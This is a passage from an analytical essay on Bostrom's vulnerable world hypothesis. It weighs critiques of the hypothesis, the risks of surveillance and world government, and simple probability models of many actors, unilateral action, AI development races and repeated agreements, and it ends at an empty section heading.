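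The calculation leaves out time, however. Suppose that one successful attack is enough, that ten people are trying, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. The chance of disaster within ten years is about 63 per cent. With five people it is about 39 per cent. If a vaccine or other protection arrives at the end of the decade, halving the group removes more than a third of the risk. Bostrom's estimate therefore fits best where protection never arrives.

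The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, also values reducing the residual as a way to buy time. He adds that its size can change because totalitarian regimes and ideologies turn some people into would-be destroyers. In his view, opposing totalitarianism would therefore reduce the danger, and creeping surveillance might increase it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. This fictional example makes his suggestion worth investigating, but it is not evidence of how many such people exist.

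Bostrom grants that partial measures can be valuable against particular threats. A new biological weapon might at first require specialist skills and equipment, so for a few years closer screening of laboratory staff could keep it from most people who would misuse it. Governments could use those years to prepare for the time when anyone could make it.

Bostrom is sceptical about waiting until a danger is clear. International agreements can take decades, and a surveillance system would take many years to build, but a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger explain how to misuse it the next. Building the system beforehand and holding it in reserve would save time, but it would create a ready-made tool for oppression.

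These arguments concern general protection, meaning protection against whatever might come out of the urn. They do not show that a combination of partial measures must fail against the dangers that really exist. If the only black balls were pathogens, monitored DNA synthesis, air filters and fast vaccines might together be enough. Bostrom's best answer is that nobody knows in advance which black balls the urn contains.

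### Whether destruction is getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's paper when it was first released, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Many people in the technology industry were then warning that guns, germs, computer hacking and other means let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson doubted this and said he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms.

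He later cited Kevin Kelly and Anders Sandberg in support. Kelly, a writer, had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

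These remarks count against the claim that the world is already drifting towards easy mass destruction. They have little bearing on type 2a, where the actors are states that can afford large support teams. If anything, the rise in Sandberg's index supports concern about those states. Kelly's claim also covers only people working alone, whereas type 1 includes small groups.

The best reply to Hanson is that a black ball could appear without any earlier trend pointing to it. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, the US military chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, who insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives, but his experience did not help him judge a weapon that worked on different principles. A chart of the power of chemical explosives would have been just as misleading. But if a flat trend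 is no evidence against the hypothesis because the danger would come as a surprise, then ordinary increases in destructive power are also weaker evidence for it.

Hanson also warned against basing policy on extreme but unlikely scenarios. Such scenarios can favour less governance as well as more, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh one set against the other. In his paper, Bostrom offers one consideration in favour of stronger governance and says that others might outweigh it, but he does not attempt to weigh the two sets of scenarios.

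### Whether invention resembles an urn

Ćirković mainly objects that the urn makes technological development look random. He compares Bostrom to a driver who despairs of repairing a car because it has tens of thousands of parts. A mechanic can repair it without knowing every part, because he has a mental map of what the main groups of parts do and which are likely to fail. Ćirković proposes a similar map of possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that people could locate the black balls and leave them in the urn.

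Bostrom had already revised the metaphor in some ways. The balls might have textures that hint at their colours, and elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. He also replaced the single hand with a crowd of people grabbing for "gold and glory, and citations".

The vulnerable world hypothesis does not require discovery to be random. The stronger reply to Ćirković is that even if everyone could see which ball was black, someone would have to stop all of them from taking it, and nobody can do that reliably under partial control. A map showing which balls are black could also guide attackers, and Bostrom points out that risk assessment sometimes increases risk by spreading dangerous information. The map would still help in deciding which protections to develop first, and Ćirković concedes that it could count as a form of the risk assessment Bostrom recommends.

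*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a contest for criticism of effective altruism, objects that the colour of a ball in the urn depends on which balls were drawn before it. An engineered virus is much less dangerous in a world that already has cheap, effective vaccines. The essay argues that if every black ball has such an antidote, people should draw many balls at once, because the danger and its antidote may then arrive together.

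The argument is correct for an urn that contains only one black ball and its antidote, but it is much less reassuring for a larger urn. Suppose there are 100 balls, one of them black and one its antidote. If people draw them one at a time, the black ball comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it still comes first about 45 per cent of the time. If there is an antidote, drawing faster also shortens the wait for it.

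A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that discovering an antidote does not make anyone safe, because somebody must still fully develop and deploy it. A dangerous technology may need to be used only once, in one place, while protection may have to work everywhere all the time. The author replied that costs matter most, and that a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. The argument still holds if "antidote" means something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger as soon as both appear, but under that definition it is much less likely that every black ball has one.

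Nielsen agrees that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes. Whether a new molecule could cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. Bostrom's definition allows for this because it refers to a set of capabilities. He also describes a vulnerability as opening when a dangerous method appears and closing when protection becomes affordable. The image of a single black ball obscures this dependence on circumstances. The world might survive a period with a dangerous combination of technologies and then become safer as other technologies are developed.

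Nielsen sees market incentives as a larger omission from differential technological development. Bostrom appeals to altruistic researchers and funders, but much of safety is a public good, which markets undersupply. Nielsen suggests taxes on technologies that harm third parties, as economists have long proposed for pollution. He admits nobody has yet worked out how to align markets with safety in general.

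### Whether anyone could test it

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also points out that statistics cannot settle the hypothesis until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. The phrase "at some point" sets no deadline, so no number of harmless inventions can refute the hypothesis. If one invention in 10,000 is a black ball, the chance of drawing 10,000 balls without finding one is still about 37 per cent. After such a run, the chance of finding at least one in the next 10,000 would be about 63 per cent. Even this calculation assumes that future inventions resemble past ones.

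A similar weakness affects the argument that if some form of matter could easily set off a planet-wide disaster, it would probably have arisen by chance already, over billions of years. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules have arisen by chance, while people who understand chemistry or physics can search deliberately.

Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet covered in grains of magnesium under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. A thin coating of oxide protects the grains, and carbon dioxide normally smothers fire, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then a chemist makes some oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide, which supplies more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations to confirm that this would work. If it would, the inhabitants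 could have learned very little about the danger from their long history of safety.

Drawing a black ball would come closer to testing the hypothesis. Bostrom's threshold is well below extinction, so there might be survivors to observe the result. But a single catastrophe would not prove that catastrophe had been extremely likely, because the world might have been unlucky.

The qualification about leaving the default condition causes more trouble, because Bostrom does not say how much policing or governance would be sufficient. If the world strengthens its institutions a little and survives a dangerous invention, a defender of the hypothesis can say the world had sufficiently left the default condition, and a critic can say the invention was never a black ball. The claim is testable only if someone specifies the required amount of control in advance.

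Part of the argument is also true by definition. One commenter on the essay pointed out that anyone who calls a technology a type 1 vulnerability has already assumed that masks and other ordinary protections will not save civilization from it. It follows trivially that the world would need more than these protections. It is uncertain whether any possible technology fits the definition.

Evidence can still make the vulnerable world hypothesis more or less plausible. Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world with a "friendly world", in which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the default condition continues, and he treats the two as ends of a continuum. He thinks fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons should make people cautious about assuming a friendly world, because all three would have been hard to predict. These examples show that nature can hold destructive surprises,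 but humanity has survived all of them under limited control.

Narrower claims are easier to check. Researchers can ask how many people could make a particular weapon within twenty years, how much it would cost, and how quickly others could deploy a defence. The answers could turn out to be wrong by a known date, and they would help in estimating the chance of survival over a particular period. The hypothesis alone does not help with that, because it would be equally true if the first black ball were ten years away or ten thousand.

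## Whether fuller control would be safer

Even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, moving from partial to fuller control makes sense only if the resulting world is less dangerous. Bostrom holds that general protection would require two capacities the world now lacks: preventive policing that stops even people whom no punishment deters, and global governance that works even when some states would gain by breaking or refusing to sign an agreement.

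### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with an imaginary system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. People and machines watch the officers for abuse.

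Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion. He expects cheaper cameras, data storage and computing to make the system affordable soon, though he does not claim that it already costs this little. At $140, he thinks it would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

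Global governance would deal with dangers from states. If nuclear powers had a strong incentive to strike first, a global authority could order them to dismantle their weapons, and it could conduct inspections as intrusive as necessary. It could also keep its own arsenal in case anyone rearmed. It would not have to run trade or taxation, or be a world government. Bostrom says that one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would theoretically be enough to prevent devastation. He uses the term "singleton" for any world order with one highest decision-making agency that can solve global coordination problems.

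Bostrom covers only one side of the comparison, because he deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of these powers. He considers those dangers already well known and thinks weighing them is outside the scope of his paper. He mentions a few, such as despots who no longer need to fear rebellion and a world government that is captured by a harmful ideology and never allows anyone to try an alternative.

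### Lasting tyranny

The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but the main ones did not last very long. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) says he thinks they could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis from power. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was very secure even while millions starved.

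Caplan thinks these systems ended because of succession. Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth as earlier leaders had. One reason was that high officials lost faith in their own system when they saw that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by closing its borders, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and eventually become too weak to defend itself.

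A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to compare with their own and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could also be fairly durable, because each state would only have to keep pace with other stagnant ones. He concedes that the evidence is thin, since there have been few such regimes and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

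Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make a totalitarian regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government could keep the population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, whom cameras would do little to expose. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen out such sceptics, and about life-extension technology that could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. If he is right, global governance is the more dangerous of Bostrom's two capacities, because it could eliminate the outside countries that helped to end earlier tyrannies. Surveillance could still help a tyranny begin.

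In a 2008 blog post on Econlib, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. His estimate also covers futures in which no world government forms, so the risk would be higher if one did. For example, if a world government had an even chance of forming, the risk in a world that formed one would be 10 per cent.

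*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a lasting tyranny would require several unlikely steps, since a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. But a world government would make domination easier, because would-be tyrants could capture one government instead of conquering many.

### Errors that nobody corrects

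A central authority could also cause a disaster by mistake. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Power was so concentrated that one man's quirks could decide the fate of millions, and subordinates were afraid to report bad news because a warning sounded like dissent. Yet Stalin developed nuclear weapons remarkably fast by making them the Soviet economy's first priority. Caplan concludes that totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously.

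A democratic world authority would presumably hear more bad news. But if it misjudged the safety of an experiment or a new technology, the mistake would affect the whole world. With many independent governments, some can refuse to follow a bad policy and the rest can learn from them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country, and that voters would understand its actions even less than they understand national politics.

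Universal surveillance could also reduce experimentation with ideas. Brewer (2022), in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, draws on Neil Richards's argument that people need privacy to develop unorthodox beliefs and that surveillance pushes them towards "the mainstream and the boring". If Richards is right, universal surveillance might suppress some of the inventions and institutions that would have made the world safer. Brewer gives no data on the size of this effect, so it is hard to weigh against a reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

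### How surveillance could fail

Brewer begins with surveillance at its best, in which good people run it, it works extremely well, the public has agreed to it democratically, and it covers the whole world. Brewer thinks it would have serious drawbacks even then, and goes on to drop these assumptions one at a time.

If the people in charge are not good, they can use the system to stay in power. Even a government that adopted it only to prevent mass destruction would be tempted to use it for other purposes, since the cameras would already be there and watching for another offence would take little extra work. A semi-authoritarian leader might use it against peaceful protest. People who wanted to cause a catastrophe would have a reason to seek jobs in the monitoring service. Replacing its officers with AI would reduce that danger, but Brewer notes that attackers could easily fool the image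 classifiers of 2022.

Democratic agreement to surveillance would be hard to get, because each person would give up a great deal of privacy for a small reduction in personal risk. If only some countries adopted it, attackers could work in the others.

A modest error rate could make the system fail. If the system stopped 99 per cent of the 8,000 would-be mass destroyers that Bostrom's guess implies, 80 would remain. If each of the 80 had a 1 per cent chance a year of releasing a pathogen that devastated civilization, the chance that at least one would succeed within a year would be about 55 per cent.

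False alarms would affect many more people. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one person in 10,000 worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, there would be eight million innocent prisoners.

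Brewer also fears that people would neglect other protections if a system appeared to work, and prefers several imperfect defences that cover one another's gaps. Governments could keep those defences alongside surveillance, but they might stop funding them if they felt safe.

Bostrom hopes that good design could prevent some abuses. Several independent parties might have to consent before the system could operate, and each official might see only the information needed for a particular decision. Brewer describes a small-scale working example. Police who suspect one person of several crimes may want to know which phones were near all the scenes. Researchers have developed a way to compare encrypted lists of phone numbers so that the police learn only the numbers that appear on every list. But in this case the police know what they are looking for. Preventive policing would have to recognize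 preparations for a new kind of attack, which requires collecting and interpreting far more information.

Waiting to build a surveillance system has risks too. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if it forestalled a worse project begun in a panic.

### Whether the claim is conditional

Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further than Brewer's and argues that a global surveillance state might increase the very risks that are supposed to justify it. Tabarrok's main reason is that the power to prevent a catastrophe does not give a government a motive to use it well. Almost every country subsidizes its farmers, for example, because the subsidies benefit a small, politically active group, even though economists have long known that they are wasteful. A surveillance state might stay rich and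 powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even start one to keep its position.

Defenders of Bostrom reply that critics have mistaken a conditional claim for a recommendation. He says something like universal surveillance would be necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous and easily used technology appeared and ordinary protections could not stop it.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Bostrom wants to hand out freedom tags today, but it does not answer Tabarrok's point about motives, which would still apply if the dangerous technology existed. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the first-strike problem trivial to solve, because the authority could prohibit an attack. But calling governance "effective" assumes that the authority is able and willing to do so. In a note, Bostrom accepts that either of his remedies could in theory make civilization more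 vulnerable overall.

### Agreements, defences and local institutions

A world without a single authority might still become much safer. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers how humanity could avoid a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be a historical example. Farming could support larger populations than hunting and gathering, so farmers gradually took hunter-gatherers' land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. Assadi writes about competition rather than catastrophe, but coordination and defence would also protect against some of Bostrom's vulnerabilities.

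Even rational states can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all, for two main reasons. First, they may be unable to prove how strong they are. The United States, for example, might find it hard to show that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them. Second, they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that country accepts 60 per cent of the disputed resources instead of fighting. The other country can't be sure that the first won't use the strength it gains to demand more.

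Technology might ease both problems. Cryptographic methods could let a state prove a fact about its weapons without revealing anything else, and states could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. But such tools can also hide cheating. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write nuclear inspection software that looked sound but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons it had kept.

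Strong agreements suit dangers created by a few states, such as an incentive to strike first. They also suit harms that build up slowly, such as carbon emissions, because members have time to notice cheating and respond. They would not stop a lone attacker with a weapon that is easy to make unless every member also policed its own population. Even then, one country outside the agreement might be enough to allow a disaster.

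If defence had the advantage, it would protect against many such attackers without anyone having to find them first. If everyone had cheap and effective protection against engineered pathogens, for example, a few would-be destroyers would be much less dangerous. Defence could also remove the incentive for a first strike if both sides had it. But if only one nuclear power could block missiles, Assadi notes, it might be able to conquer the world. The protection also may not last. The sea probably protected the hunter-gatherers of some remote islands from farming societies until those societies had ships that could reach them.

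Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way to bring about such an advantage in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", which stands partly for "defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them without giving anyone power over others, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software. The proposal is close to differential technological development, with more emphasis on avoiding central control. It could greatly reduce the danger from pathogens and computer attacks. It would do little about carbon emissions, which involve no attacker, and it would fail against a weapon that had no affordable defence.

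The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can manage shared resources without state coercion or division into private property. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved to the next one each day. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. Ostrom later argued that towns, regions and countries could reduce carbon emissions through overlapping efforts, without waiting for a global treaty.

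Institutions like Alanya's can handle gradual harms when the people involved can see who is cheating. If one fisher takes another's spot, the victim loses a day's catch, and the others can respond before much damage is done. Nobody could respond in time to a person who released a pathogen capable of killing billions. Local institutions might notice some attackers early, but they could not stop all of them. Agreements, defences and local institutions would fail, even together, against a weapon that is easy to make, hard to detect and impossible to defend against. Bostrom thinks universal surveillance may be necessary against this kind of weapon. No one knows whether such a weapon is possible.

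### A worked comparison

Invented numbers can show how the risk of tyranny might weigh against the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that partial control carries a 0.2 per cent annual risk of catastrophe and never leads to tyranny. A central authority would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny as soon as it was founded, but would cut the annual risk of catastrophe to 0.02 per cent whether or not it became tyrannical.

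Under partial control, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for T years is 0.998^T. Under the central authority, the chance of avoiding both catastrophe and tyranny for T years is 0.9 × 0.9998^T. Partial control gives better odds for about the first 58 years, and the central authority does after that.

This treats tyranny and catastrophe as equally bad. To drop that assumption, let b be the badness of tyranny relative to catastrophe, so that 0 means tyranny is no worse than freedom, 1 means it is as bad as catastrophe and 2 means it is twice as bad. The central authority has the lower expected loss if b is less than

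$$b^* = 10\left[1-\left(\frac{0.998}{0.9998}\right)^T\right]$$

| Time horizon | Partial control: no catastrophe | Central authority: no catastrophe or tyranny | Central authority: tyranny without catastrophe | Central authority is better if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98% | 90% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 50 years | 90% | 89% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 100 years | 82% | 88% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 500 years | 37% | 81% | 9% | 5.9 |
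| 1,000 years | 14% | 74% | 8% | 8.4 |

Someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe should prefer partial control when considering the next 100 years, but the central authority when considering the next 500. Someone who thinks tyranny is more than ten times as bad should always prefer partial control, because even certain catastrophe would be better than a 10 per cent chance of tyranny.

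A factor of ten is not absurd if "catastrophe" means the devastation of civilization, in Bostrom's sense. The survivors of a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity might recover within a few generations, whereas a permanent tyranny would harm everyone born after it began. If catastrophe means extinction, the comparison depends on whether life under the tyranny would be worth living.

The result also depends on when tyranny might arise. A 10 per cent chance at the founding is a transition risk, which the world faces only once. If the authority instead had a 0.1 per cent chance of turning tyrannical every year, the chance of avoiding both tyranny and catastrophe for 1,000 years would fall from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, which is still better than the 14 per cent under partial control. But if the annual chance of tyranny were above about 0.18 per cent, and tyranny were as bad as catastrophe,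 the authority would be worse than partial control over any period.

Better defences could instead make partial control the safer option. Suppose that each year brings a 2 per cent chance of discovering lasting protection against catastrophe, under either partial control or a central authority, and that this protection would not end a tyranny. Partial control would then end in catastrophe about 9 per cent of the time. The central authority would end in catastrophe or tyranny about 11 per cent of the time, mostly because of the risk at its founding. If tyranny is as bad as catastrophe, the two are equally safe in the long run when the chance of finding protection is about 1.6 per cent a year, an average wait of roughly 60 years. If people can expect protection sooner, they would do better to keep partial control while they look for it.

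## Models of many actors under incomplete control

The comparison between partial control and a central authority used an assumed annual risk of catastrophe. Under partial control, that risk depends on how many people, firms or states could cause a catastrophe, how likely each is to do so, and how many of them are subject to control.

### Coverage

Suppose that N actors could each cause a catastrophe, that each has a chance q of doing so in any year, and that control reliably stops a share c of them. If the actors behave independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

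$$1-(1-q)^{(1-c)N}$$

With 1,000 actors and a q of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent a year without any control and 9.5 per cent if control covers 90 per cent of the actors. If cheaper equipment then raises the number of actors to 10,000, the chance returns to 63 per cent, even though control still covers 90 per cent of them. Coverage would have to rise to 99 per cent to bring the chance back to 9.5 per cent.

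For a given q, the annual risk depends only on the number of uncovered actors. If the number of actors with access, N, doubles every ten years, the uncovered share must halve every ten years to keep the risk constant, so coverage must reach 99.7 per cent after fifty years. Even then, a constant risk of 9.5 per cent a year leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving the fifty years. For the annual risk to fall, the uncovered share must halve in less time than N takes to double.

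The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same arithmetic without a separate term for control. In his model, the median survival time in years is about 0.7 divided by the product of the number of actors and each actor's annual chance of causing a catastrophe. To estimate how many people might one day be able to engineer a civilization-ending pathogen, he counted those who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes that each of 180,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which makes the median survival time 3.8 years. If an attacker also needs a great deal of money, the count of capable entities falls to 2,755 and the median rises to 251 years.

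The two answers differ 65-fold because of one assumption about cost. The one-in-a-million figure is also an assumption, and Sotos accepts that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer organisms today. But his definition of a capable actor is useful because it includes only those who could make the weapon, deliver it and overcome any defences, so a good vaccine programme can reduce N just as policing raises c.

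### Shared causes

Actors may not behave independently. A war or a popular ideology could make many of them dangerous at once. Suppose that control leaves 100 actors uncovered and that each still has an average chance of 0.1 per cent a year of causing a catastrophe, but that this chance is 1 per cent in one year out of ten and zero in the others. The average annual risk is then 6.3 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if the actors are independent. Concentrating the danger in fewer years lowers the risk because a year with several catastrophes counts the same as a year with one.

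Bunching is worse if control fails in the bad years. If control covers everyone in the nine calm years and nobody in the tenth, coverage still averages 90 per cent. But the tenth year almost certainly ends in catastrophe, so the average annual risk is 10 per cent.

Actors also differ. If ten of the 1,000 pose all the danger, each with a 10 per cent chance a year of causing harm, a system that covered only the other 990 would have 99 per cent coverage and leave the annual risk at 65 per cent. A system that covered just those ten would remove the risk with 1 per cent coverage. So c should measure the share of the danger that control reaches, not the share of people. Would-be attackers have a strong reason to hide, so a system that misses them is easier to build than one that finds them.

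### The unilateralist's curse

Someone can also cause a catastrophe while trying to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty imaginary countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the more countries make estimates, the more likely the highest one is too high.

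Let V be the true value of a project, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

$$1-F(-V)^N$$

If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, at least one does so about 50 per cent of the time, and with twenty, 97 per cent. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. A real example is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same before him.

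Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who could go ahead alone hold back enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. They might do this by requiring an estimate well above zero before acting. If the values of possible projects vary as widely as the errors in the actors' estimates, four actors do best when each goes ahead only if its estimate is above 1. This would cut the chance of the harmful project from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while a project with a value of +1 would still happen 94 per cent of the time. The actors could also vote. A majority of five would approve the harmful project about 3 per cent of the time, whereas it would go ahead 58 per cent of the time if any of them could act alone.

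*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could avoid it even without communicating. But each would need a rough idea of how many others could act, and a single actor who ignored the principle might still cause the harm.

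The curse also applies to vetoes. If an agreement with a value of +1 needs the consent of twenty states, at least one will wrongly reject it 97 per cent of the time. Partial control can therefore make protective treaties too hard to conclude, as well as making dangerous projects too easy to start.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession as an objection to their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it.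 The record also contains no case in which civilization was devastated, so a long list of useful rebels is weak evidence of how often one person's mistake could cause a harm that outweighs all their successes.

### Racing to be first

Rivalry gives actors a reason to take risks they recognize. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first powerful AI. They say the model also fits other technologies that give the winner a large advantage.

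Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

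In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own safety level. Suppose first that teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se, so it gains εse/µ. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

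$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, including two cases in which teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
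| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. More information about capabilities also increases it, which the researchers found surprising. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety precautions to stay in the race. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leading team cuts precautions too if the second team is close behind.

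There are exceptions. If µ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. If µ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

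Other research provides some evidence for the effects of competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour influenced how safely people played. These findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game in which unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would act if a rival's recklessness could kill them too.

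### Repeated dealings

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, but states and firms usually deal with each other for years. A state or firm that cheats may therefore lose more from future retaliation than it gains immediately.

Suppose two states each decide every year whether to keep an agreement. In a given year, each gets R if both keep it and P if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T, where T > R > P. Each state gives next year's payoff a weight w relative to this year's. This weight is below 1, and it is lower if the state is impatient or thinks the relationship may end.

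Suppose that each state complies until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − w). Cheating now is worth T this year and P in every later year, or T + wP/(1 − w) in total. Complying is at least as good if

$$w\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the threshold is 0.5. If a new technology raises T to 9, perhaps because a secret lead in it would be decisive, the threshold rises to 0.75. Two states that each have a weight of 0.6 would keep the agreement before the invention and break it afterwards, although neither has become more hostile or less patient.

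The problem is worse if many states must comply. If ten states have weights that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, all of them comply when T is 5. When T is 9, each state has only an even chance of being patient enough to comply, and the chance that all ten comply is about one in a thousand.

One argument against unrestrained technological acceleration is that cooperation needs rules that stay the same long enough for people to learn them. Technology has shifted the advantage between attack and defence many times, but these shifts often took decades or centuries, so states had time to settle into new arrangements. If change is much faster, states may not know the payoffs T, R and P, or whether their rivals see them the same way.

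Fast change also lowers w. Suppose a patient state values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, but sees a one-in-five chance that an invention will make the agreement worthless by then. Its w is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is too low when T is 9.

An agreement that relies on permanent retaliation can be persistent, but it is not resilient, because a single false alarm ends it for good. States could instead retaliate for a limited time and then return to cooperation, but deterring cheating this way requires more patience. With the original payoffs, two years of retaliation would deter cheating if w were at least 0.62, while one year would not be enough for any w below 1.

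### When danger restrains both sides

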